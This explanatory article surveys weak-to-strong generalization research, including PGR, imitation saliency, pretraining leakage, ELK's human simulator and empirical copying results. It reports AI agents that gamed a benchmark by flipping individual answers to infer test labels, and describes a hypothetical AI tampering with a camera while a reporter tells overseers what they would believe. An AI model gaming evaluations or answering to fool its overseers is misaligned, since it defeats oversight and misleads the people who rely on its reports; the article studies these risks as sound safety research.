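# Imitation saliency and pretraining leakage: two ways weak-to-strong generalization experiments may mislead

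## What is a weak-to-strong experiment, and what does it stand in for?

A weak-to-strong experiment trains a capable AI model on labels from a less capable one, then measures how far the capable model outperforms its teacher. Researchers use it as a stand-in for the harder problem of people supervising AI systems whose work they cannot check. The design comes from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, who found that the stronger model usually outperforms its teacher, a result they called weak-to-strong generalization. They also pointed out that imitation saliency and pretraining leakage may make the problem look easier in these experiments than it is. How much researchers can learn about superhuman AI from the experiments depends heavily on both.

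### Supervising work that nobody can check

Developers steer AI assistants largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human raters compare a model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works well as long as raters can tell good answers from bad ones. Burns and colleagues consider a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. No human could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted and is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Developers could still train the model on human judgements, but it is unclear how it would then behave in cases that humans can't judge.

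In 2023 nobody had a superhuman model to experiment on. Earlier research had mostly either treated the problem in theory and toy examples or studied people supervising the models of the day, which leaves out what makes the problem hard: the model is more capable than its supervisor. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, acknowledges that the real case could not be studied directly and proposes an analogy in which a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the superhuman one. The analogy preserves the gap in ability between supervisor and model but loses whatever is peculiar to human mistakes.

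The substitution is practical because researchers can use any pair of models, don't have to hire labellers, and can run a single experiment quickly. They can also choose tasks whose correct answers they already have, which lets them score the results. People supervising a superhuman model would not have correct answers to check against.

Researchers had long used one model to teach another. In knowledge distillation, a large model usually teaches a small one to do the same job with less compute, whereas in weak-to-strong training the more capable model is the student. Much of the work on learning from noisy labels assumes that errors are random, but a small model's errors cluster on the items that are too hard for it, and a student could in principle learn that pattern along with everything else. Scalable oversight methods try to make the human a better supervisor, for instance by having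 models criticise each other's answers. Weak-to-strong training instead leaves the supervisor as weak as it is, with the goal that the student will generalize beyond it.

### Three training runs

Each experiment needs a task with known correct answers, and three training runs.

The researchers first create the *weak supervisor* by finetuning (further training) a small pretrained model, which has so far only learned to predict text, on correct labels for the task. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues split each dataset in half, keeping related items together, such as questions about the same passage. They trained the small model on one half and used it to label the other. Because the model had never seen that half, its labels included the mistakes it makes on new material. The labels were soft, meaning each was a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that an answer is right, instead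 of a yes or no.

The researchers then finetune the *strong student*, a larger pretrained model, on the supervisor's labels. In *naive finetuning*, the simplest version, the training objective rewards the student only for matching those labels, including the mistakes. The student never sees the correct answers. On the language tasks, the researchers even used agreement with the weak labels to decide when to stop training.

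The last run finetunes the same large model on correct labels to produce the *strong ceiling*. Burns and colleagues take its score to represent "everything the strong model knows" about the task. This is a working assumption, since a single training run on correct labels may not bring out the best a model can do. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), a study of weak-to-strong reward models, reports that students trained with a method called ANCHOR finished on average 0.11 points above their ceilings when tested on the kind of data they had trained on. The margin is tiny, but it means students can score above the ceiling.

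For all three runs, Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, which share an architecture and a pretraining dataset and span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. This series does not include the released GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor in the paper is a member of the series roughly as capable as GPT-2. The team checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, which risks tuning a method to the test, so they held back GPT-4 itself and about half of the language tasks.

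### Performance gap recovered

The three runs give three scores, and Burns and colleagues combine them into one number, the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 60 percent of test items correctly, the student 75 percent and the ceiling 90 percent. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so PGR is 0.5. PGR would be 0 if the student scored 60 percent, 1 if it scored 90 percent, and negative if it did worse than its supervisor.

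A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, including its mistakes, would also score 0, as EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, points out in its replication of the experiment. But a student can also score 0 by matching its supervisor's 60 percent accuracy while getting quite different items wrong, so PGR alone cannot show how much the student copied. To measure copying, researchers need student-supervisor agreement, the share of test items on which the two give the same answer.

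PGR is unreliable when the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong ceiling is small, which matters for reading almost every result in this field. If the supervisor, student and ceiling score 88, 89 and 90 percent, PGR is again 0.5, but a one-point change in the student's score moves it to 0 or 1. In the earlier example, the same change would have moved PGR by only 0.03. With 1,000 test items, chance alone shifts an accuracy near 89 percent by about one point. In general, the uncertainty in the student's score is divided by the size of the gap, which is itself a difference between two noisy measurements.

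The effect also appears in published results with moderate gaps. In *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024), where the gap was about 21 points, a student with an accuracy of 0.775 ± 0.009 has a PGR of 0.421 ± 0.042, so the error bar is almost five times as large. The measure breaks down when the gap disappears or turns negative. EleutherAI had to set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored above 0.999 in accuracy, which left no gap to recover. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) leaves PGR blank wherever the weak model beats the ceiling, because the denominator is then negative and the ratio is meaningless.

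Theorists define PGR in terms of error. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) uses excess risk, which is how far a model's expected error exceeds the best attainable. It also adds a second measure, the outperforming ratio, which compares the weak-to-strong student with the same strong model finetuned directly on the small set of correct labels available. If this second ratio is below 1, finetuning on those labels would have worked better than using the weak supervisor. PGR does not measure this, because its only baseline is the supervisor.

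### Three kinds of task

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on three families of task.

The largest consists of 22 public language datasets covering ethics, commonsense reasoning, sentiment, inference between sentences and other subjects. They turned all 22 into yes/no questions, splitting each multiple-choice question into several items that each pair the question with one candidate answer to be judged correct or incorrect. They then balanced the two classes, so guessing scores 50 percent.

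The second family is chess puzzles from the website Lichess. The model reads the moves that led to a position and has to produce the best next move, whereas in the language tasks it only accepts or rejects a given answer. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student.

The remaining task family is the closest to how developers align models in practice. It uses the private data on which OpenAI trained ChatGPT's reward models, which predict which of two replies a human will prefer. Each item is a conversation with two candidate replies and a human labeller's choice between them, which is treated as the correct label. The model scores each reply, and the difference between the scores gives the predicted probability that the labeller chose one over the other. Burns and colleagues measured only how often the prediction was right. They did not train an assistant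 against the resulting reward model, so the experiment does not show whether a good PGR would hold up under that training.

With naive finetuning the three families gave very different results:

| Task family | Share of the gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors; often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
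| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; can exceed 40% when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT preference data | Usually about 10%; almost never above 20% | No clear improvement |

Burns and colleagues found that students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, and they note that this shouldn't be taken for granted. EleutherAI found the same on language tasks with openly available models. When a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a Llama model with 8 billion, PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that had a gap to measure.

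The size of the effect is less settled. Burns and colleagues report that on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovers about half the gap under a GPT-2-level supervisor, but they give a median of about 25 percent for the smallest supervisor with the largest student. The lower figure matters more the further one expects future models to surpass people. The paper's best-known figure, nearly 80 percent, comes from a different training method, which adds an auxiliary loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. The chess trend is more worrying, because more capable students recover a smaller share of the gap. The preference data, the task family most like real alignment work, gave the poorest result.

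From this the team concluded that naive RLHF "will likely scale poorly" to superhuman models without further work. In the conference version of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) wrote "may scale poorly" instead. The numbers had not changed, but the milder wording fits them better, because they come from experiments where small models stand in for people, and whether such results carry over to RLHF on a superhuman model is in dispute.

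### The method since 2023

These first results came from 2023 models, but researchers still use the design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (November 2025) presents the same three steps and formula as background and lists papers that had adopted them. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the design to safety and preference data, using training pipelines that include RLHF and its variant with AI raters, and looks for cases where the student is confidently wrong in the supervisor's blind spots. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests weak-to-strong reward models on kinds of preference data they had not been trained on. Under naive training, they scored 6.37 points below a model trained on correct labels from the new data, but the supervisor's weakness accounted for only 1.15 of those points. The rest came from the change in data and would have appeared even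 if the reward models had been trained on correct labels.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to AI agents. The supervisor was a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student a 4-billion-parameter one. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning published methods on chat preference data and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the agents' best method then scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code.

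That does not mean the problem is solved. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which made the test set in effect part of their training process. Some worked out individual test labels by flipping one answer at a time and checking whether PGR went up. Anthropic reports that the team disqualified the entries in which it detected cheating. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on a production-scale Claude model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

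### Why a student might do better than its labels

Burns and colleagues expected a large pretrained model to do better than the flawed labels it was trained to reproduce, because of what it had already learned in pretraining. They argue that a model that can write complicated code should also have some internal grasp of whether a piece of code does what the user asked. If so, the supervisor doesn't need to teach that skill. It only has to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the task calls for, and flawed labels may be good enough for that. Researchers use the term *elicitation* for getting a model to use knowledge it already has.

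EleutherAI offers a more exact version of the argument, which compares two rules that could explain the student's training labels. The rule "label each item with the correct answer" fits most of the labels, while "label each item as the small model would" fits all of them. But pretraining has made some rules easier for the student to learn than others, much as a statistician's prior makes some hypotheses likelier before any data come in. If pretraining has made the correct answer easy to represent and the small model's quirks hard to represent, a limited amount of finetuning will lead the student to the correct answer, even though copying the small model would fit the labels better.

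On this account, weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not fitting its labels too well. This account may also help explain the poor result on preference data. Burns and colleagues suggest in the 2024 version that base models may not readily represent which reply a labeller would prefer, which would leave little for the weak labels to bring out.

### Two ways the stand-in may flatter the result

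On this account, the outcome depends on how easily the student can represent its supervisor's judgements and how easily it can represent the truth. The analogy is weakest here, because a superhuman model with a human supervisor may differ from today's pairs of models in both respects.

*Imitation saliency* is how easily a model can represent and copy its supervisor's judgements, including the errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if they are also trained on human writing. Today's strong models, by contrast, were not trained to predict the small models that supervise them in these experiments. A superhuman model might therefore learn to say what a human would say (theorists call such a model a *human simulator*), where today's strong models tend towards the correct answer.

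*Pretraining leakage* occurs when a model's pretraining data includes examples of humans performing the target task. Burns and colleagues think it very likely that simple science questions like those in SciQ, one of their 22 datasets, appear in GPT-4's pretraining data in some form. The weak labels may therefore only be bringing out a skill the model already learned from human examples. Superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out because the pretraining data would contain no such examples of it.

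Burns and colleagues raised both points in the paper that introduced the method. They wrote that weak imitation "may inflate generalization performance today" and that leakage could make their results "overly optimistic". They presented the set-up as removing a major flaw of earlier work, its reliance on supervisors stronger than the model, and made closing the remaining gaps a priority for later research.

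## Why might a superhuman model copy human errors?

The imitation saliency argument holds that a superhuman model finetuned on human labels may end up predicting its labellers instead of reporting the truth. It has four steps:

1. A model pretrained on human writing learns to predict what people think and say, and more capable models do this better.
2. When people label work that they cannot fully judge, they make mistakes, and many of the mistakes follow a pattern. A reviewer who can't follow a long program might, for instance, approve it because the comments are tidy.
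3. A model that predicts the labeller fits those labels, mistakes included, more closely than a model that reports the truth.
4. Finetuning favours whatever fits the labels, so it may turn the model into a predictor of the labeller.

Burns and colleagues describe the outcome as a model that gives human-level answers while its superhuman abilities stay latent. Most of the argument also applies to today's experiments, except that pretraining has not taught the student models to predict their small supervisors.

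### The human simulator and the direct translator

The argument is older than weak-to-strong experiments. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI chooses actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show. Some of its possible plans are too complicated for people to follow, and a few would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the picture looks fine after the diamond has gone. To predict that picture correctly, the AI must represent the tampering internally. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train an extra component, the reporter, to read that internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

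*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* supposes that the AI and the human each reason with a network of linked variables. The human has a variable for where the diamond is, while the AI might have one for what occupies each point in space. A reporter called the *direct translator* works out from the AI's variables what the human's variables should be, and answers from those. Another, the *human simulator*, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer. If the tampering is good enough to fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

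The training questions come from simple situations that people understand. If the labels are perfect, both reporters get every question right, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. If people mislabel any question, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. Weak-to-strong experiments focus mainly on mistakes in the labels, but in the diamond example a developer could remove every mistake and still end up with a human simulator.

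It then matters which reporter is easier for training to find. The direct translator can be more complex than the human simulator, even though it only maps between two sets of concepts while the simulator models how a person reasons. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator's size depends only on the human's picture of the world, whereas the translator can grow with the AI's. Their example is a version of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, in which the AI tracks individual cells and people know only larger objects that they infer from cell counts. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells behind each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The rules by which people expect objects to behave grow more slowly, so the human simulator is shorter to describe once the objects are large enough.

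*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a blog post that preceded the report, points out that a model that already predicts people has another shortcut. It can reuse its existing machinery to produce human-sounding answers, but may have to build new machinery to put its own thoughts into words. Christiano and colleagues consider this reuse almost inevitable if the reporter and the rest of the AI train together, but they give it little space because they think a reporter could learn to simulate people from scratch anyway.

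Penalising the human simulator has proved difficult even in theory. One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state, on the assumption that a human simulator ignores most of that state. But a human simulator could use the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible, then answer as if it were real. The Center's researchers reject a method if they can conceive of one case in which it fails, so their work shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is.

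### How many labels would it take?

A toy calculation shows how label errors could outweigh a model's strong initial preference for the truth. The numbers do not come from an experiment.

Suppose that people give yes/no labels, and that the truth matches 80 percent of them and a human simulator 95 percent. One way to compare the two rules is to ask how many bits it takes to record the labels for someone who already has the rule's predictions. A rule that matches a share *p* of the labels needs, on average,

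$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per label. That comes to about 0.72 bits for the truth and 0.29 for the human simulator, a difference of 0.44. Now suppose that pretraining gave the truth a head start of 100 bits, which means the model initially treats it as 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable than the human simulator. The head start is gone after 100 / 0.44, or about 230 labels.

The result depends heavily on how much better the human simulator fits:

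| Labels the truth matches | Labels the simulator matches | Labels needed to cancel 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | about 230 |
| 95% | 97% | about 1,090 |
| 80% | 82% | about 2,400 |

The last row resembles a student that can barely predict its supervisor's mistakes, which may be the case when small models supervise large ones. Imitation saliency would move a superhuman model towards the top row. It would also shrink the head start, since a model that already represents human judgement needs few extra bits to specify the human simulator. With a head start of 10 bits, 23 labels would be enough in the top row.

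In real finetuning, the student could also learn something between the two complete rules, such as the truth with a few human prejudices added. The calculation still illustrates how, with enough labels, an advantage on every label overtakes any fixed head start. Burns and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, writing that naive finetuning with unlimited data should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Their students trained on limited data for a few passes at most, so a good PGR partly reflects training that stopped before imitation was complete.

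### Does a strong model contain its supervisor?

In Bayesian terms, learning means shifting probability among hypotheses as data comes in. If a strong model has the weak supervisor among its hypotheses, enough of the supervisor's labels should shift its probability toward that hypothesis. If the hypothesis starts with probability 2⁻ᵏ, the strong model's total log loss on the labels can exceed the supervisor's by at most *k* bits, however many labels there are. The strong model therefore ends up predicting the labels about as well as the supervisor could, which makes it puzzling when a strong model outperforms its supervisor.

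A 2025 LessWrong post, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, argues that a strong model may contain all the weak model's hypotheses without containing the weak model itself. Suppose the weak model assigns probability one half to a coin always landing heads and one half to it always landing tails. Labels drawn from it one at a time will be a mix of heads and tails. A student that has both of those hypotheses but none for a fair coin has no hypothesis that fits the mix. The post compares simulating the weak model to emulating an old video game console, which takes far more powerful hardware than the console had.

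A reader objected that the example is unfair because this teacher's real behaviour would be all heads or all tails. That is correct for a single run of flips. In a footnote, the author defends separate draws by arguing that real training sets consist of many texts, each sampled independently. Even if that is right, the example only shows that a somewhat stronger model may lack the hypothesis it needs to copy its teacher. A much stronger model probably has that hypothesis, and the author concedes that mimicry should return as the gap between teacher and student widens, at least with enough data.

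The post explains how students do better than their teachers in much the same way as EleutherAI, but adds an analogy. Someone who learns from a textbook full of typos but considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos, so they learn roughly what a corrected edition would have taught. Human misconceptions are different because a model trained on human writing has seen many of them thousands of times in grammatical sentences.

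The author also argues that GPT-4 could easily have copied its supervisor, a finetuned GPT-2, if GPT-4's pretraining data had included a lot of that supervisor's output. A model pretrained on human writing and supervised by humans is in the same position.

The author proposes treating the weak labels as softer evidence. The student might only double the odds that a label is right, instead of taking it as certain. The author notes that this alone only slows the shift towards mimicry, so the total influence of the labels also needs a limit, with each new label counting for less than the last. In the toy calculation, a low enough limit would stop the labels from ever using up the 100 bits. The author admits that the formal details are hurried, and doubts that the idea improves the prospects for superhuman performance.

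### How well do language models predict people?

The most direct evidence for the argument's first step comes from psychology. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) finetuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on the choices of 60,092 people in 160 experiments, including gambles, memory tests and games of exploration. They then had the finetuned model, Centaur, predict each choice made by people it had not been trained on, given what that person had done so far.

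They scored the predictions by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives more probability to what the person actually chose. Centaur scored 0.44, specialised models that psychologists had built for each kind of experiment scored 0.56, and the original Llama scored 0.58. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialised models and 56 percent for Llama. So even without special training, Llama predicted people's choices nearly as well as the specialised models.

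*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) tested fourteen smaller models on the same data. Before finetuning, larger models predicted people better, both on the original experiments and on eighteen new ones. Finetuning nearly eliminated this difference on the original experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match the paper's reproduction of Centaur, but larger models kept most of their lead on the new ones. A superhuman model would need to predict human judgements in situations nobody had collected training examples for, so its size should help.

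Yet people remained fairly unpredictable. In the main comparison, eight finetuned models of very different sizes all scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on the original experiments, so they may have hit a ceiling. Even the best typically gave the actual choice a probability of only about 60 percent. Some of the remaining error is presumably due to chance variation in human behaviour, which no human simulator could predict. The 95 percent in the toy calculation may therefore be too high, although people are likely to be more consistent when judging facts than when choosing between gambles.

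Most of these experiments also provide little evidence about mistakes, because a choice between two gambles often has no correct answer. Binz and colleagues' test on logic problems from a law school admission test is more relevant. They had kept logical reasoning out of the training data, and finetuning improved the score from 1.92 to 1.65, which raised the typical probability of a person's actual response from about 15 percent to only about 19 percent. In board games, too, some choices are better than others. Oh and Gobet describe work by Kuperwajs and colleagues, who trained neural networks on 82.8 million moves from a game of four-in-a-row. The networks revealed patterns in human play that an existing model of how people plan their moves had systematically missed. But these networks were built for one game, so it is unclear how well a general language model would do.

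Critics have also questioned what Centaur learned. Oh and Gobet cite reports that it keeps most of its accuracy when it is given little more than the participant's earlier choices. A model that only continues a person's habits could not predict which questions will mislead a labeller. But when Oh and Gobet replaced the content of the tasks and the feedback with placeholders, their own models lost about three quarters of their gains from finetuning and fell below chance, so those models evidently relied on the content. Oh and Gobet also cite a finding that post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, makes models match human behaviour less closely.

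### From predicting people to answering like them

A model may be able to predict what people would say without giving their answers as its own. A doctor can often guess what a patient believes about an illness and still give the correct diagnosis. Imitation saliency is a practical problem only if finetuning on human labels makes the model give the answers it predicts people would give.

Centaur offers some evidence that finetuning can make a model imitate people. Binz and colleagues trained it to match what people chose, using the same kind of objective as naive finetuning on human labels. When it then played a two-armed bandit game by itself, where the player must learn which of two options pays better, it did about as well as human participants and explored in a similar way. The added parameters amounted to only 0.15 percent of the original model's. Most of the learning also took little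 data. By Oh and Gobet's figures, their largest model made about two thirds of its improvement on a sixteenth of the dataset.

However, Centaur's training made it obvious that the task was to predict people. The text presented each experiment as a record of a participant's session, including earlier choices, and even a sixteenth of the data contained more than half a million choices. Labels on a factual question carry no such cues, so a student model may reasonably treat the task as answering the question. Binz and colleagues also did not establish that Llama had a better strategy for the bandit game that finetuning then suppressed. Their result therefore shows that finetuning can make a model act like a person, but not that it will make a model stop using knowledge it already has.

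In another of their tests, Centaur stood in for human players in a set of economic games and had to predict the moves of either a human or an artificial agent with matched statistics. It was right 64 percent of the time about the humans and 35 percent about the artificial agent. This gap fits the imitation saliency argument, in which a model finds people easier to predict than machines. However, human players had shown the same pattern in the original study, so Centaur may have reproduced their difficulty with artificial agents rather than revealing a limit in its own ability to predict them.

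### Why the worry may be overstated

Much of the case for optimism rests on how useful the truth is to a capable model. To predict the world well, a model has to track what is actually happening, whatever people believe about it. Reading off an answer it has already computed could take less computation than simulating a person's reasoning about the question. Christiano and colleagues regard this difference as one of the more hopeful leads for training a direct translator, because it may grow as the AI gets larger. They could not rule out that a carefully chosen dataset would make answering honestly take less computation than simulating the human, though they also describe cases in which the simulation still takes little.

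They are even more optimistic about mistakes in the labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative, so that honest answers aren't penalised for their wording or in close calls. An AI critic could point out how the labeller might be wrong, and the labeller could decline to judge if doubt remained. If a few labels determined whether training produced an honest model or a human simulator, developers might be able to trace those labels by their unusual influence on training, then check or discard them. Training with fewer labels would also help. If 10,000 were enough, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would give the human simulator little or no advantage.

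In the toy calculation, these measures would bring the two match rates closer together or end training before the head start ran out. They would work best against mistakes that a labeller can recognise once somebody points them out. Where people cannot follow the explanation either, the same mistake would remain despite the critic and appear in too much of the data to look like an outlier. Using several labellers has a similar limit, because it averages out individual slips but not shared misconceptions.

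Burns and colleagues themselves found that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is the best experimental evidence against the worry. If that trend held for human supervisors, copying would become less of a problem as models became more capable. But the supervisors in the experiments were small models rather than people, so the trend is also compatible with the imitation saliency argument.

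## How much do strong models copy weak supervisors today?

Strong students in today's experiments copy many of their supervisors' mistakes, but larger students copy fewer than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues studied this copying by tracking students' accuracy during training, measuring how often students agreed with their supervisors, and comparing students of different sizes.

### Overfitting within a single epoch

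Overfitting usually means that a model memorises particular training examples, which tends to take several passes through the data. A student trained on weak labels can also overfit by learning the kinds of mistakes its supervisor tends to make and repeating them on new items. This can happen within a single epoch (one pass through the data).

Burns and colleagues found signs of this copying on the ChatGPT preference data, where each student trained for one epoch. When supervisor and student were close in size, the student's accuracy against the correct labels typically rose throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first but began to fall well before the epoch ended, as fitting the weak labels more closely made the student worse at the task.

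To measure how much accuracy was lost this way, the team found when in training each student scored best on the correct test labels. Stopping there would have added about 5 percentage points of PGR on the preference data. On the language tasks, where students trained for two epochs, it would have added 15 points over the final model and 10 points over the team's actual rule, which was to stop based on agreement with the weak labels. That rule therefore avoided only about a third of the loss.

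Choosing the stopping point this way can reveal the problem but not solve it, because it requires correct labels, and anyone who had those could train on them directly. The gains are also probably a little too high. Test scores are noisy, so the best of many scores partly reflects luck, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. On the language tasks, the second epoch also allows ordinary memorisation, so the smaller figure from the preference data is cleaner evidence.

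### Agreement with the supervisor

A student that answered every item correctly would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues found that naively finetuned students often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than that, across all three task families and all model sizes.

To see what such a figure implies, suppose that a supervisor is right on 70 of 100 yes/no items, and that the student agrees with it on 90 percent of those 70 and on 60 percent of the other 30.

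| | Student agrees | Student disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right (70 items) | 63 right answers | 7 new mistakes |
| Supervisor wrong (30 items) | 18 repeated mistakes | 12 corrections |

The student agrees with its supervisor on 63 + 18 = 81 items and is right on 63 + 12 = 75. Its 5-point gain is the number of corrections minus the number of new mistakes. Agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy by 11 points, which is the number of repeated mistakes minus the number of new ones. So on yes/no items, whenever agreement is higher than the supervisor's accuracy, the student repeats more of the supervisor's mistakes than it makes new ones.

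A student can repeat its supervisor's mistake without copying it. On a yes/no item, two wrong answers are always the same, so the student may match the supervisor only because the item was hard. Comparing the student with the strong ceiling helps to separate copying from difficulty.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using openly available models on 15 of the language tasks. Their supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters and their students had 7 to 9 billion. Of the items that the supervisor got wrong and the strong ceiling got right, the students answered 71.9 percent correctly. On the other 28 percent, they gave the supervisor's wrong answer, although the same pretrained model could learn the right one.

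That 28 percent is a rough measure of copying. Two training runs of the same model rarely produce identical answers, so some of these mistakes would have occurred anyway. But Goel and colleagues trained their students with the auxiliary confidence loss, which discourages copying, so naive finetuning might well have given a higher figure.

Following the supervisor also has benefits. Where the supervisor was right and the strong ceiling wrong, the students were right 42.2 percent of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge passed on by the supervisor, though chance differences between training runs may explain part of it. Still, the supervisors clearly had some knowledge that the ceilings lacked. Before finetuning, the strong models averaged 75.1 percent accuracy. Training on correct labels added 11.2 points, but a student that was right wherever its ceiling or its supervisor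 was right would have gained 14.1. A method that stopped students from following their supervisors altogether would lose this knowledge.

### Larger students copy fewer mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that the larger the student, the less it agreed with its supervisor, even though larger students have more capacity to fit whatever labels they train on. The decline was especially steep on items the supervisor got wrong. It remained when the team took the models' confidence into account, and it appeared without early stopping. Agreement also fell with student size on the preference data and on chess puzzles.

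This can be consistent with the finding that students overfit most when the gap is large. A large student can become much more accurate than its supervisor early in training, so it has more accuracy to lose when it begins to copy. It may lose some of that lead and still finish with fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than a small student.

The trend could also arise because larger models know more. On yes/no items, a student agrees with the supervisor's mistake whenever it gets that item wrong, so a model that knows more would agree with fewer mistakes even if its tendency to copy had not changed. Chess is a useful check because a position usually has many wrong moves, so two players can both be wrong without agreeing. Larger chess students also agreed less with their supervisors overall, but their PGR fell too, which shows that copying less is not enough for good generalization.

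Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may find it hard to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data is limited. If they are right, this is the core of the disanalogy. The students would be doing well partly because they are bad at copying their supervisors' errors, which naive finetuning trains them to do, and a model that copied those errors better would do worse.

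Suppose the supervisor in the example above is still right 70 percent of the time, but the student now agrees with 98 percent of its right answers and 95 percent of its wrong ones. Agreement rises from 81 to about 97 percent, and the student's accuracy drops from 75 to about 70 percent, so it loses almost all of its gain over the supervisor. Yet the student may know just as much about the task as before. Burns and colleagues similarly expect that if two strong models are equally capable at a task, the one that imitates the labels better should generalize worse under naive finetuning. They tested the idea with artificial errors that are easy to copy.

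The encouraging trend may not extend to human supervisors, because larger models are better at predicting people.

### Evidence from distillation

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that neural networks are surprisingly poor at copying each other. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a student's fidelity, meaning how closely it matches its teacher's predictions, from its accuracy on new items. It finds that a student's predictions can differ greatly from its teacher's even when the student has the capacity to match them perfectly. One explanation it examines is that training fails to make the student match the teacher even on the training items.

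In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues gave students the same architecture as their teachers. The students significantly outperformed the teachers on image recognition and language modelling. However, Burns and colleagues point out that these students started from random weights and had access to correct labels, so their gains may not have come from failing to copy their teachers.

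These results make it less likely that poor copying is specific to the GPT-4 family. That is mildly good news for human supervision, because if networks generally struggle to reproduce another system's judgements, they might struggle with human judgements too. But another distillation result suggests that the difficulty may shrink as training data grows. When Stanton and colleagues enlarged an image dataset, CIFAR-100, with artificially generated pictures, the student matched its teacher more closely and became less accurate on the test set.

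### When a student cannot fit the mistakes

Theorists have tried to work out when a student trained on flawed labels becomes more accurate than those labels. Their explanations differ, but in each one something keeps the student from learning the supervisor's mistakes.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes when it cannot fit them without getting other examples wrong. Their example is a rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule would label a review that calls the film "an incredible waste of time" positive, and one that calls it "a horrible waste of time" negative. A student that gives paraphrases the same label can only fit the rule's mistake on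 the first review by getting the second wrong.

The argument needs two conditions. The student must be *robust*, meaning that it gives similar items the same answer. The data must also have *expansion*, which means that sets of correctly labelled items have enough mislabelled neighbours. For reviews that belong to one true class and that the rule labels, the simplest version of the result is

$$\text{err}(f,y)\le \text{err}(f,\tilde y)+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right)+\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r$$

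Here err(*f*, *y*) is how often the student is wrong, and err(*f*, *ỹ*) is how often it disagrees with the weak labels. The supervisor's error rate is α, the strength of expansion is *c*, and *r* is the share of items on which the student is not robust. If α is 0.2, *c* is 0.8 and *r* is zero, a student that disagrees with 20 percent of the weak labels has an error rate of at most 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16, which is lower than its supervisor's. A perfect copy of the supervisor would disagree with none of the labels, so the formula would limit its error rate to −0.04. Since an error rate can't be negative, a perfect copy can't be robust on every item.

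Lang and colleagues tested the rule, a very crude supervisor, in a small experiment on real film reviews. The student was a simple classifier on top of a pretrained model's sentence representations. Among the negative reviews the rule labelled, it was wrong on 11 percent, while the student was wrong on 4 percent in the worst of five runs. Among positive reviews, where expansion was weaker, the rule was wrong on 33 percent and the student on 35. This pattern matched the theory, since the calculated limit on the student's error was below the rule's error rate only for negative reviews.

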